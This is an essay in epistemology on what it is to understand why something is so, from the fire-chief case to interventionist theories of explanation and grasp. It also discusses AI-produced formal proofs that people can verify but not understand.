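# Understanding why: grasp of dependence relations and the limits of AI explanations

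## Knowing that something is so and understanding why

Understanding why something is so differs from knowing that it is so. Someone can know that an eclipse took place, or that a bar of metal rusted, without knowing what caused it. For a long time epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, paid little attention to this difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), understanding became a central topic again only at the end of the twentieth century. Many philosophers now hold that a person understands why something is so when they grasp what it depends on. The debate has recently gained practical importance because AI systems have begun to reach conclusions that people can confirm but cannot yet explain.

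One of the best-known cases in that debate is a house fire, which Duncan Pritchard introduced in *Knowledge, Understanding and Epistemic Value* (2009) and Stephen Grimm retells in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*. In Grimm's retelling, a family comes home to find that their house has burned down. The young son asks the fire chief why, and the chief tells him that faulty wiring caused the fire. The boy takes the chief's word for it. Because the chief is a reliable source and uses words the boy can follow, the boy now seems to know what caused the fire. Yet Pritchard denies that he understands why the house burned down: "He has no conception of how faulty wiring might cause a fire". The boy could correctly repeat the answer to his friends, but he would have no basis for answering if one of them asked whether the house would still have burned with the electricity switched off.

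Philosophers describe such cases using p for the fact to be explained and q for whatever explains it. The boy knows that p without the fire chief's help, since he can see from the ruins that the house burned down. The chief's answer lets him know that p because of q. This takes more than knowing both p and q, as another of Grimm's examples shows. A father may know that his son has hives and can hardly breathe, and that the son has just eaten peanuts, yet fail to connect the two. Even after the chief has made the connection for him, the boy at the fire seems not to understand why p.

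Everyday speech blurs some of this. It sounds natural to say that the boy "knows why it burned down", and Pritchard accepts this. He objects only to saying that the boy "understands why".

Another reason to distinguish understanding from knowledge is that understanding comes in degrees. The boy and an investigator who has worked out the cause from the wreckage both know that the house burned down because of faulty wiring. On the usual conception of knowledge, neither knows this more than the other does, but the investigator plainly understands the fire better.

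### The traditional view and the case against it

The view Pritchard criticizes goes back to Aristotle. Translators have usually rendered his word *episteme* as "knowledge", but several scholars think "understanding" is closer. On Jonathan Lear's reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, a person with episteme knows a thing and also grasps its cause or explanation. Aristotle seems to have required an appreciation of how observable things follow by deduction from first principles, which is a very demanding standard for everyday cases such as understanding why a coffee cup spilled. The modern version drops that requirement but keeps the link to causes. Peter Lipton, whom Grimm quotes, wrote that a person who comes to understand why has not acquired "some sort of superknowledge, but simply more knowledge: knowledge of causes".

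This position is attractive because it requires no mental ability beyond those that give people ordinary knowledge, and because it fits the way people ask questions. Most people are satisfied when they hear that the cup spilled because a knee hit the table.

To test this view, we have to say what it is to know a cause. On the usual account, which Grimm calls the propositional model, a person knows the cause of p if and only if they know that p is so because of q. Knowing a cause then means accepting, on good grounds, a true statement that links cause and effect. Having the causal information somewhere in one's head is not enough, as the example of the father and the peanuts shows.

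The boy in the fire case knows that the house burned down because of faulty wiring, so by that formula he knows the cause. If understanding were simply knowledge of causes, he would also understand why the house burned down, but he does not. Understanding must therefore require something more, which Pritchard suggests is some conception of how the cause might bring about the effect.

A defender of the traditional view can answer that the boy knows one cause and only lacks the steps in between, such as a current heating a damaged wire until something next to it catches fire. But the chief could recite those steps too, and the boy could memorize them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* describes a student who memorizes many facts from a textbook, and so knows a lot while seeming to understand very little. If taking one cause on trust doesn't give the boy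 understanding, it is not obvious that taking five on trust would.

A more promising objection is that the boy may not know the cause in the first place. A child with no notion of what wiring does may not believe that faulty wiring caused the fire, only that whatever the fire chief said is true. Grimm raises this worry, and it has some force. We could change the case so that the boy knows, say, that wires carry electricity and that electricity can be dangerous. Then he does seem to know the cause, but he also seems to understand, at least slightly, why the house burned down. So the argument needs a boy who grasps the statement well enough to believe it but not well enough to understand why the fire happened. How much room there is for such a case is disputed, and Grimm himself defends the traditional view by arguing that there is more than one way to know a cause.

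Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that knowledge of causes is not enough for understanding. Whether understanding requires such knowledge at all is a separate question. Some critics deny that it does, partly because some explanations do not seem to involve causes. For instance, there is a reason why 17 is prime, but nothing caused it to be prime.

*The Epistemic Value of Understanding-why* (Hu, 2021) gives two conditions that philosophers generally accept despite these disputes. A person who understands why p must have a true belief of the form "p because q", and must also grasp how p depends on q. Philosophers have not agreed on what grasping is, so for now the word is a label for whatever the boy is missing.

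### Understanding why and understanding a subject

People also use "understand" in senses other than understanding why something happened. Understanding that a meeting starts at two o'clock is hardly more than knowing it, whereas understanding quantum mechanics or the American Civil War is a much larger accomplishment. Philosophers call this larger kind objectual understanding because its object is a whole body of information.

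Someone can understand why one thing is so without understanding the subject it belongs to, or the reverse. A person who finds that the tumble-dryer is unplugged understands why it will not run, but may have no idea how dryers work. A specialist may understand number theory very well but have no idea why one particular theorem holds.

Understanding why something is so and understanding a whole subject also differ in how much error they allow. Suppose that faulty wiring caused a house fire and the owner blames an arsonist. The owner does not understand why the house burned down, even if the arson story is coherent. A person can understand a whole subject despite more serious errors, at least according to the philosopher Catherine Elgin, whose example the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy relates. A second-grader thinks that human beings descended from apes, whereas biologists hold that humans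 and the other great apes share a common ancestor. The child's central belief is false, strictly speaking, but Elgin still credits her with some grasp of evolution. Other philosophers would allow false beliefs only about peripheral parts of a subject. The stricter standard applies to a single conclusion, such as a theorem or a recommended chess move, so a wrong explanation does not give anyone an understanding of why the conclusion holds, even if everyone finds it satisfying.

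The feeling of understanding is no substitute for understanding either. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel was wary of tying explanation to understanding because an answer can clear up a questioner's puzzlement and still be scientifically useless. Henk de Regt later responded by distinguishing the feeling of understanding from understanding itself, and argued that a person can have either without the other. The psychologist Frank Keil has found that people often overestimate their understanding of how things work. They believe they know how a helicopter gets its lift or how pedals drive a bicycle, but turn out to be quite wrong. A fluent explanation from a person or an AI can produce the feeling without the understanding.

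### Conclusions that arrive checked but not understood

The boy learned about the wiring by testimony, the philosophers' term for coming to believe something because a person or system says so. Testimony works well for plain facts. If someone who knows the timetable tells a traveler that the next train arrives at 4:15, the traveler now knows it too. Understanding seems harder to pass on. Myles Burnyeat, a scholar of ancient philosophy, held that speakers often pass on knowledge by expressing it, but do not normally pass on understanding this way. A teacher may explain diabetes well to a class that still doesn't understand it. Not all philosophers accept Burnyeat's claim, but the fire case gives it some support.

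A formal proof at first seems like the opposite of testimony, because it leaves so little to trust. Mathematicians usually write proofs for one another and skip the steps a trained reader can fill in, but a formal proof includes every step, written in a language exact enough for a computer to check. The most popular such language among mathematicians is Lean, which *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes as a programming language and proof assistant for writing precise definitions, statements and formal proofs.

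The computer checks the proof, but people still have to make sure that the statement is the one they care about. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, illustrates the danger with Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number of at least 3. Someone might type this into Lean as a claim about all natural numbers. In Lean, 0 is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the typed statement is false. Lean will still accept it as well-formed, though no proof of it will pass the check.

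A careful reader therefore wants to confirm four things: that the formal statement matches the intended one, that the code compiles without errors, that it proves exactly that statement, and that the proof is valid. Someone who has confirmed all four has about as good a reason to believe the theorem as anyone ever gets, but they can do so without following the argument. For nearly everyone, then, the finished check works after all as extremely reliable testimony that the theorem is true.

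AI systems now produce many such proofs. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* credits the results to an internal model. Xena notes that in around 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem, so "checked in Lean" does not always mean that the main theorem was checked. In *After the heroes*, Neal McBurnett (2026) says he downloaded all the formal proofs in the release and checked that they were internally consistent, "not that I understood any of them". In November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified as correct an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). McBurnett reports that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said of it, "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

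Some philosophers think this is reason enough not to call the code a proof. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should be something people can share and follow, and that it should give them understanding. This is partly a dispute about a word, since the theorem is true whatever one calls the code. But the code does lack the understanding they ask of a proof, and Pritchard finds much the same thing missing in the boy. Human experts can sometimes supply it later. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) is about an AI proof of a related result that experts have managed to unpack, and presents it as an exception among recent AI proofs.

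Buzzard's remark implies that mathematicians lack something even the boy at the fire has, which is a cause to name. They know that the theorem is true but can't say briefly why. The code contains all the reasoning, but having the code doesn't give them an explanation, just as the two unconnected facts didn't give one to the father whose son ate the peanuts. An AI system could easily state in a few sentences which facts the theorem rests on. Anyone who simply took those sentences on trust would then be in the same position as the boy.

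People will be in the same position whenever they rely on superhuman reasoning, meaning reasoning by an AI system that reaches conclusions people had not reached and could not easily reach unaided. They may have excellent grounds for accepting such a conclusion and still not see what it depends on. An explanation from an AI might show them, or it might only give them more to take on trust.

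## Dependence relations and what-if questions

The boy at the fire could not say what would have happened if the electricity had been off. The philosopher of science James Woodward builds his theory of explanation on such questions. In *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (1997), he calls them "what if things had been different" questions, or what-if questions for short, and holds that explanations work by letting people answer a range of them. His theory specifies the kind of information the boy could not supply, though it is about explanations rather than the people who receive them.

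### An outcome among its alternatives

Woodward was reacting to an older theory of Carl Hempel's. According to Hempel, to explain something is to deduce it from a law of nature plus facts about the circumstances, and so to show that it was to be expected. In *Explanation*, Woodward discusses two well-known counterexamples. In the first, John Jones regularly takes birth control pills, and no man who does so ever gets pregnant. It follows that Jones will not get pregnant, but the pills don't explain why. In the second, the sun stands at 45 degrees and a ten-meter flagpole casts a ten-meter shadow. Using the laws of optics, we can deduce the length of the shadow from the height of the pole, or the height of the pole from the length of the shadow, but only the first deduction explains anything.

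Woodward thinks that both bad explanations fail because the thing we want to explain does not depend on the thing that is supposed to explain it. Jones would not have become pregnant without the pills either. A taller pole would have cast a longer shadow, but the shadow also gets longer toward evening while the pole's height stays the same.

His main example of a good explanation comes from physics textbooks. A long, straight wire carries positive charge, spread evenly along its length, and we want to know why the electric field near it is as strong as it is. The textbook treats the wire as a row of many short segments, each acting like a point charge. By Coulomb's law, a segment with charge dq contributes a field of dq/(4πε₀s²) at a point a distance s away, where ε₀ is a constant of nature. When we add up all the segments, the contributions that point along the wire cancel out. What remains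 points straight away from the wire and has the strength

E = λ/(2πε₀r)

where λ is the charge per meter and r is the distance from the wire. If the wire carries one microcoulomb per meter, the field ten centimeters away is about 180,000 volts per meter.

This would have satisfied Hempel, since the figure follows from a law. Woodward is more interested in what else we can work out from the derivation. Twice as far from the wire, the field would be half as strong, about 90,000 volts per meter. With twice the charge, it would be 360,000 at the original distance. For a different shape, we have to go back to Coulomb's law and add up the contributions again. A small sphere carrying 0.2 microcoulombs produces the same 180,000 volts per meter at ten centimeters from its center, but only 45,000 at twenty centimeters, because the field around a sphere falls with the square of the distance.

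The derivation also shows what makes no difference. Replacing copper with iron does not change the field if the charge stays the same, and neither the wire's mass nor the experimenter's identity matters. Woodward counts this as part of the explanation because it helps us see what the field does and does not depend on.

In his terms, the explanation places the actual field in a "space of alternative possibilities" and shows which conditions lead to one alternative rather than another. He takes the ability to answer a range of what-if questions to be both necessary and sufficient for explanation. This is a strong claim because it means that an explanation need not mention a law. "A knee hit the table" can explain a spilled coffee cup because the cup would otherwise have stayed upright. The fire chief's answer also barely qualifies, since there would have been no fire if the wiring had been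 sound. So the boy does have an explanation, and his trouble must lie in what he can do with it.

### Why correlation is not enough

A low barometer reading often comes before a storm, but a drop in air pressure causes both. The reading does not explain the storm, even though in one sense the storm would not have come if the barometer had not fallen, since the air pressure would then probably have been normal.

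Suppose that storms come on 20% of all days, but on 70% of the days when the barometer reads low. A person who sees a low reading should then put the chance of a storm at 70%. But if that person pushes the needle down by hand on days picked by lottery, storms will come on only about 20% of those days. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for this difference. Here P(storm | low) is 0.7 and P(storm | do(low)) is 0.2, where "do" means that the reading was set rather than merely observed.

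Woodward's what-if questions ask what would happen if a factor were set by an intervention, rather than merely observed. An intervention is a change to one factor that affects the outcome, if at all, only through that factor. The definition includes "if at all" because an intervention is supposed to test whether the factor makes a difference, so the definition can't assume that it does.

He places several conditions on an intervention. It must take over the factor completely, as a hand on the needle does when it stops the needle from following the air pressure. It must not affect the outcome except through the factor. Giving patients a pill, for example, may raise their hopes enough to speed their recovery even if the drug does nothing. The intervention also must not be correlated with some other cause of the outcome. If the person at the barometer pushes the needle down only when the air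 pressure is low, storms will tend to follow the pushing, but not because of it. Finally, the other causes of the outcome must stay as they were, apart from any that the factor itself affects.

Natural processes, as well as human actions, can count as interventions if they meet the conditions. The tides depend on the moon although nobody can move it, and Woodward allows even physically impossible interventions.

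Whole theories can share the barometer's problem. The encyclopedia gives an example in algebra, which we can illustrate with a greenhouse. Suppose that each extra hour of sunshine warms the greenhouse by two degrees, and that a plant grows one millimeter for each extra hour of sunshine and three more for each extra degree. Each extra hour then adds seven millimeters, one directly and six through the warmth. Someone else might propose that sunshine adds all seven millimeters directly and that temperature has no effect. Both theories fit the records of ordinary days equally well, however many days there are. But if someone switched on a heater, the first theory predicts three millimeters of growth per extra degree and the second predicts none, so at most one of them can explain why the plant grew.

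### Invariance and explanatory depth

To work out what the field would be around a different wire, we have to assume that Coulomb's law would still hold. Woodward calls a generalization invariant if it keeps holding when an intervention changes the conditions it mentions. Accidental truths fail this test. Suppose all the coins in my pocket are dimes. This generalization stays true when the weather changes, but it doesn't mention the weather. If I change the condition it does mention by putting a penny in my pocket, the penny stays a penny and the generalization becomes false.

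Invariance comes in degrees. One of Woodward's examples is a rule that relates a plant's height to the water and fertilizer it gets:

height = a₁ × water + a₂ × fertilizer + other influences

Here a₁ and a₂ are fixed numbers that give the effect of each extra unit. The rule may work well for modest changes, but it will fail if someone heats the plant to 1,000 °C. Many philosophers would say that such a rule is not a law of nature and therefore cannot explain anything by itself. Woodward points out that Coulomb's law also fails at distances so small that quantum effects become important. He concludes that the two rules differ only in degree and that each can explain things within the range where it holds. If he is right, biology and economics can offer real explanations even though they have few strict laws.

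In *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, Hitchcock and Woodward (2003) use invariance to say why some explanations are deeper than others. Under Galileo's law of free fall, an object dropped from a height of h meters lands after t seconds, where h = 4.9t². A stone that falls 19.6 meters therefore lands after two seconds. The law also covers other heights, but it can't be used to work out how long the same drop would take on Mars. Newton's laws give h = (GM/2R²)t² for short drops, where G is a constant, M is the planet's mass and R is its radius. GM/2R² is about 4.9 for the Earth and about 1.9 for Mars, so the stone would take a little over three seconds to fall on Mars.

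Newton's explanation is deeper because it lets us answer more what-if questions about the stone. Newton's laws show how the fall depends on the planet, which Galileo's law treats as fixed. Hitchcock and Woodward regard this as perhaps the most fundamental way for one explanation to be deeper than another. They also stress that depth depends on how fully a generalization describes what would happen to the original object in different circumstances, not on how many different objects it covers.

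The number of right answers alone is not an adequate measure of depth either. Hitchcock and Woodward construct a doctored version of Galileo's law that is correct for a handful of chosen heights and wrong for all those in between. They compare it to a broken watch, which shows the right time twice a day. To explain how long a stone took to fall, a generalization has to hold for heights close to the actual one, not just for a few scattered ones.

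A deeper explanation can also be less accurate. A theory of plant physiology would answer many questions that the rule about water and fertilizer does not, but it might predict the height of a given plant less well. So someone who can predict an outcome very accurately may still have a shallow explanation of it. This matters when people use Woodward's theory to judge explanations of AI systems, because such explanations are often tested by whether they help someone predict what a system will do.

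### Dependence without causes

In his 1997 paper, Woodward assumes that all explanation is causal, in a broad sense of the word. *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that his followers, known as interventionists, can instead accept that there are other kinds of explanation without trying to account for them.

Jaegwon Kim had already argued for kinds of dependence other than causation in *Noncausal connections* (1993), an essay first published in 1974. When someone strikes a match and it lights, the lighting depends causally on the striking. Xanthippe, the wife of Socrates, became a widow the moment he died in prison, wherever she was, and nothing had to travel from the prison to her to make her one. Her widowhood depended on his death, but his death didn't cause it in the way that striking a match causes a flame.

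First Things' *Cambridge Non-Events* describes an objection to this example that Paul Helm made in 1975. Xanthippe need not have changed in herself when she became a widow, since only her relation to Socrates changed. Helm argued that such a change is not an event, and so cannot depend on another event. He may be right about events, but there is still a correct answer to why Xanthippe was a widow, and a person who understands it can say what would have made a difference. If the couple had divorced a year earlier, Socrates would still have died, but she would not have been his widow. This also shows that her widowhood depended on his death, and not the reverse.

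Kim's other main example is the relation between a whole and its parts. Earley's *How Philosophy of Mind Needs Philosophy of Chemistry* quotes him as saying that the properties of a whole may depend on the properties of its parts and the relations between them, and that perhaps even the existence of a table depends on the existence of its parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphysical Explanation* gives the example of a vase that is fragile because of its crystalline microstructure. With a different microstructure, the vase might have survived a fall, even though the microstructure does not come first and produce the fragility later, as faulty wiring produces a fire.

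Interventions do not fit these cases very well. Interventionists require a cause and its effect to be logically independent. Blanchard (2020) points out in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem* that without this rule, John's crying would count as a cause of his crying loudly. Given that Socrates and Xanthippe were married, his death logically guarantees her widowhood, so there is nothing to find out by experiment.

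What-if questions still make sense here. We can therefore use "dependence relation" broadly, for any relation in which one thing would differ if another differed, excluding cases like the barometer, where a common cause is responsible. Causing is one such relation, and being made up of parts is another. Mathematical truths are harder to fit in, because it is not clear what it would mean for 17 not to have been prime.

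### Is the theory circular?

Woodward uses interventions to explain causation, but he defines an intervention in causal terms. An intervention must cause a change in one factor and must not cause the outcome by another route. Critics have long complained that theories of this kind are circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that in one sense these critics have understated their case, because an intervention must meet so many causal conditions.

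Woodward accepts that his theory does not reduce causation to anything simpler. He argues that it is still useful, because we can tell whether something is an intervention on a factor without first knowing whether that factor causes the outcome. Consider a drug trial in which a coin toss decides who gets the drug. The researchers need to know that the coin toss does not affect recovery except through the drug, and that the patients who got the drug were not healthier to begin with, but they don't need to know already whether the drug works.

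The theory also has consequences that conflict with rival theories, which an empty definition could not have. If a gardener fails to water a plant and it dies, the failure is a cause under Woodward's theory, because watering would have saved the plant. Some other theories require a continuous physical process that carries energy or momentum from cause to effect. Under those theories, the failure is not a cause, because nothing passed from the gardener to the plant.

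I think the reply works, but it requires us to assume that some causal claims are true in order to test others, as Woodward himself says. Most adults who ask why a house burned down already know enough about fires and electricity to do this. A small child knows much less, and the theory doesn't explain how he could get started.

### Which variables, and how much detail?

I think Franklin-Hall (2016) raises the more serious objection in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*. It concerns the choice of variables, the features an explanation treats as able to vary. Suppose a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red is shown a scarlet card and pecks. It seems better to say that the pigeon pecked because the card was red than because it was scarlet, since any other shade of red would have had the same effect.

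Woodward tries to account for this preference with a requirement he calls proportionality. Roughly, an explanation should describe the cause in just enough detail that different states of the cause go with different states of the effect. "Scarlet" seems too detailed, because a change from scarlet to crimson would not stop the pecking.

Franklin-Hall answers that this depends on the alternatives we choose. Woodward accepts almost anything with at least two possible values as a variable, so we could use one whose only values are scarlet and cyan, a greenish blue. The pigeon pecks at scarlet but not at cyan, so cause and effect match perfectly, and the scarlet explanation meets the requirement after all.

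An explanation does not need to cover all the conditions under which the pigeon would or would not peck. If it did, red would be a better explanation than scarlet, but the best would be that the pigeon saw something red *or* got food *or* had its chin tickled *or* had its cerebellum stimulated with electricity, since it would have pecked in any of these cases. Similarly, an ecologist who knows that foxes have eaten most of the rabbits would have to say that there were too many foxes, or a flood, or an outbreak of rabbit flu, and so on. Ecologists don't talk like this, because such a list does not tell us what actually happened to the rabbits.

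Franklin-Hall argues that preferring explanations that hold under a wide range of background conditions does not help either, because we can write those conditions into the variable itself and get an even stranger explanation that passes every test. She concludes that Woodward's theory needs some further limit on which variables are acceptable.

Blanchard defends the theory by appealing to its view that the purpose of explanations is to identify interventions that would have changed the outcome. The red explanation contains everything in the scarlet-or-cyan one, because turning the card cyan is one way of making it not red. It also covers green, yellow and every other color. The long list, however, lacks some of what the red explanation contains. It implies that the pigeon would not have pecked if there had been no red card, no food, no tickling and no shock. It does not imply that changing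 the card alone would have been enough, because the list leaves open that somebody was also tickling the pigeon. It even suggests that we could have prevented the pecking by stopping the tickling, when nobody was tickling the pigeon. The red explanation is therefore better than both rivals.

This seems to me a good answer to the pigeon case, and it does not require a list of approved variables. According to Blanchard, Woodward no longer thinks the red explanation is better than one that gives the pigeon's response to every shade separately.

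A different problem about detail remains. We can explain why a car sped up by saying that the driver pressed the gas pedal, or by describing all the engine parts that connect the pedal to the wheels. The second explanation answers every what-if question that the first one does, as well as questions about what would have happened if one of the parts had failed. Franklin-Hall considers it uncontroversial that Woodward's theory favors the more detailed explanation in cases like this. If so, it is hard to see why we should stop at engine parts and not go on to describe atoms.

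Woodward's discussion of gases illustrates that more detail about the actual course of events need not mean more answers to what-if questions. Suppose a gas expands into a larger container and settles at a new pressure. A complete record of the paths of its roughly 6 × 10²³ molecules would describe everything that happened. But we could not learn from it that almost any other starting arrangement of the molecules would have led to the same pressure, or what would have led to a different one. An explanation in terms of temperature and volume does better on both counts.

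Still, this works only against a bare record of what happened. A theory that let us calculate the result for every possible arrangement of molecules would answer all the questions that temperature and volume do, and many more, but no human could do the calculations. If we still prefer the simpler explanation, part of the reason must be that people can use it. Franklin-Hall mentions a similar proposal by the philosopher John Campbell, to prefer variables that we can already control. For example, we can often change what someone does by talking to them, but we cannot easily do it by adjusting their neurons.

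## What it is to grasp a dependence relation

Woodward's theory covers the information an explanation contains, but leaves open what has to happen in a person's mind for that information to become understanding. The boy at the fire had a true explanation and could do very little with it. Grimm thinks he can describe what the boy lacked and still hold the traditional view that understanding why is knowledge of causes.

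### Two ways of knowing a cause

His argument begins with arithmetic. Someone adds 207 and 86 on a calculator instead of working out the sum herself, and gets 293. She now knows the sum, but only as she might know a train time she had looked up. Philosophers would not call this a priori knowledge, which rests on reason alone. A friend might add that the sum is *necessarily* 293, meaning it could not have been different, but she can take that on trust too, without seeing that it must be so. To see that, she has to think about the numbers themselves.

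Grimm takes from the philosopher Laurence BonJour the idea that what she would then see is not a proposition. BonJour's example is that nothing can be red all over and green all over at once. We first notice how one color excludes the other, and then put it into words. BonJour earlier held the opposite view, but changed his mind because of a point that goes back to an 1895 dialogue by Lewis Carroll. Carroll's tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but won't accept the conclusion. Giving him the further premise that the conclusion follows doesn't help, since that is only one more statement for him to accept.

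According to Grimm, "knowledge of causes" is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean accepting, on good grounds, the proposition that p because of q, or seeing how a change in q would lead, or fail to lead, to a change in p. He calls the second account the modal model, because philosophers use "modal" for what could or must be the case. Only a person who sees the connection between q and p understands why p, and that connection is a relation between things in the world.

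The parallel is not exact, since the sum could not have been different and the fire could. Grimm says that his view of causes doesn't depend on any view of arithmetic. He also admits that people sometimes seem to see relations that do not exist, as when someone thinks a falling barometer causes storms. So he allows that it may be better to say we grasp our own mental model of the relations. On that version, understanding also requires the model to be accurate.

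The modal model gives Grimm a reply to the fire case. If the boy only accepts what the chief tells him and repeats it to his friends, he knows the cause only in the weaker sense, and Pritchard is right that he doesn't understand. But he may also see that the house would still be standing if the wiring had been sound, other things being equal. Then he knows the cause in the stronger sense, and Grimm says that the boy has some understanding of why the house burned down. Perhaps nobody can really believe a "because" statement without seeing this. If so, the weaker kind of knowledge doesn't exist, and Pritchard has no counterexample.

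This reply sets a very low standard. Suppose a mechanic tells a driver that her car stalled because of a bad solenoid, and she has never heard the word. She can infer that the car would probably have kept going with a good solenoid, just from knowing what "because" means, but she has learned almost nothing about why cars stall. Likewise, the boy can say that sound wiring would have prevented the fire, but not whether switching off the electricity would have. So if answers to what-if questions are to show understanding, they should include some that a person can't infer from the explanation's wording alone.

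### Degrees of understanding

Grimm accepts that the fire chief understands the fire much better than the boy does, but he thinks the difference is only one of degree. When Grimm chops onions and his eyes water, he takes himself to understand why. The cause is the onions, not the time of day or the color of his shirt. A chemist understands it better because she knows that chopping releases certain sulfur compounds into the air. Unlike Grimm, she can say that another vegetable with the same compounds would also make his eyes water, and that an onion bred without them would not.

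Grimm rejects the view that only the chemist understands. If understanding required the chemist's knowledge, he argues, we would have no reason to stop at chemistry. A physicist could say why those compounds behave as they do, so by the same standard the chemist would not understand either. People would then lack most of the understanding they ordinarily credit themselves with.

Grimm (2015), in *Understanding and Transparency*, develops the idea with what psychologists call causal maps. Suppose a woman in a coffee shop bumps her table with her knee and her cup spills. A map of this has a point for each thing that could have been different: the position of her knee, the time of day, the music, the color of the cup and whether the cup spilled. The only arrow to the spill comes from the position of her knee. A person could accept on an expert's word that this map is accurate. But because the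 points stand for things that can vary, to grasp the map a person must be able to anticipate how changing one of them would change the others or leave them as they were.

Grimm uses the same kind of map to explain what it is to understand a whole subject. Understanding the US House of Representatives means grasping a much larger map, which shows how bills become laws and how committees form. He therefore sees no deep division between understanding why something happened and understanding a subject, though many other philosophers do.

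Grimm has been less settled on whether it matters how a person came to grasp a dependence relation. The philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig imagines a room full of falsified history books. A reader picks up the only accurate one by chance and learns that the Comanches dominated the southern plains because of their superior horsemanship. She could so easily have picked a false book that many philosophers would deny that she knows this. Kvanvig thinks she still understands it, because she can answer many questions about it. In the paper with the onions, Grimm tentatively agrees. In the later one, he argues that someone who reads animal entrails and hits on a real cause by a one-in-a-million chance does not understand anything. Both verdicts may be right, because whoever wrote the accurate book presumably knew the history, whereas nothing connects the entrails to the facts.

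### Models of what depends on what

In *Beyond Explanation*, Dellsén gives an account of what it is to understand a phenomenon, such as heat or the atom, and of what makes one person's understanding better than another's. On this account, a person understands a phenomenon if and only if they grasp a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of its dependence relations. The model is accurate if it does not misrepresent those relations, and comprehensive if it does not leave them out. The more accurate and comprehensive the model is overall, the more the person understands.

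Accuracy and comprehensiveness can conflict. A scientist may include more factors by simplifying some in ways that are strictly false, and still understand more as a result. How good someone's model has to be before we say that they "understand" depends on the context. For example, a physician and an ecologist who both understand human mating will have quite different models of it.

Dellsén counts information about what does *not* depend on what as part of the model. He illustrates this with Galileo's argument against the idea that heavier objects fall faster. If they did, a light stone tied to a heavy one should slow the heavy one down. But the two together weigh more than the heavy stone alone, so they should also fall faster than it does. They cannot do both, so the rate of fall doesn't depend on weight. Dellsén thinks we then understand falling a little better, although we have not learned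 what the rate does depend on. He concludes that a person can understand a phenomenon to some degree without having an explanation of it. But he agrees that understanding why something is so requires an explanation.

Höhl, in *Scientific Understanding*, disagrees about Galileo. On her reading, he also gave a reason why the rate of fall is independent of weight, namely that the alternative is contradictory. Without a reason, she argues, we would only have replaced a misunderstanding with no understanding. She supports this with a case from zebrafish research. Biologists noticed that two mutant strains looked very similar, although each lacked a different protein. They guessed that the two proteins worked together in one pathway, and an experiment confirmed it. If the experiment had instead shown the proteins to be independent, Höhl argues, the biologists would have had a better model of the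 proteins but no idea why the mutants looked alike.

Dellsén could accept this. The biologists would have failed to understand why the mutants looked alike, but might still have understood the proteins slightly better. Höhl's more damaging criticism concerns the word "grasp", which Dellsén uses as shorthand for the relation between a mind and a model, whatever that turns out to be. Höhl takes him to mean only that the mind has access to the dependence relations, and she argues that a scientist must also be able to put them into explanations. That seems reasonable to ask of scientists, who are her subject, but too much to ask of someone in a coffee shop who sees why a cup spilled without ever saying a word about it.

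Linnemann and Michels (2026), in *Scientific understanding as dependency-grasping*, find fault with the models themselves. Their main example is a pair of equations that biologists use for predators and prey. If x is the number of hares and y the number of lynx, then

dx/dt = αx − βxy

dy/dt = δxy − γy

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two populations grow. Hares multiply at a rate α and are eaten by lynx at a rate that depends on β. Lynx increase by eating hares, at a rate that depends on δ, and die at a rate γ. We could draw this as a map with arrows from each factor to the populations it affects. The map would be accurate and complete by Dellsén's standards, but Linnemann and Michels point out that it omits the cycles in which the populations rise and fall, with a rise in hares always followed by a rise in lynx.

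The missing detail affects the answers to what-if questions. If the hares bred faster, there would be more lynx on average but no more hares, although the arrows would probably lead us to expect more hares. To see why, we can divide the second equation by y, which shows that the lynx population grows at a rate of δx − γ per lynx. Over a full cycle the lynx return to their starting number, so this rate must average zero. The average number of hares must therefore be γ/δ, which does not depend on how fast the hares breed.

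Linnemann and Michels therefore want models that show how much one thing depends on another, not only whether it does. They also want scientists to know where their models stop working. For example, someone who counts the fish in a lake with a net should know that the count leaves out fish small enough to slip through the mesh. These requirements are sensible, but they only add to what a person has to grasp. Linnemann and Michels deliberately take no position on what grasping is, and a student could memorize the two equations as easily as the arrows.

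### The student who learned the formulas by rote

Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, imagines a biology student who has learned his subject in this way. He is studying how gene variants disappear from a population by chance. The usual models assume that any animal is equally likely to mate with any other. But many animals mate mostly with their neighbors, and variants then disappear faster than the models predict. Biologists often keep these models anyway and correct for this by entering a population size smaller than the actual head count, which they call the effective population.

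There are different formulas for different circumstances. A standard one, for a group with m breeding males and f breeding females, is

effective population = 4mf/(m + f)

With 10 males and 90 females, this gives 36. In the simple model, a population of N animals loses 1/(2N) of its genetic variation in each generation. The group therefore loses about 1.4% per generation, rather than the 0.5% we would expect from a head count of 100.

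The student has memorized the formulas and when each one applies. He gets the standard exercises right and can even answer some what-if questions, such as what the effective population would be with 20 males and 80 females (64). He has a correct explanation of the rate of loss, he believes it, and he learned it from a good teacher. But he has no idea why he should put 36 into the model when there are 100 animals. Strevens concludes that the student understands only to a limited degree, because he doesn't properly grasp what an effective population is. Memorizing the definition as well would not help unless he could use it.

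The formula works because males supply half the genes of the next generation, however few males there are. With only 10 males, chance has a large effect on which of their genes are passed on. A student who saw this could deal with cases that the formula does not obviously cover. If one of the 10 males fathers all the young, the rote student still counts 10 males and answers 36 again. The right answer is about 4, because only one male is breeding.

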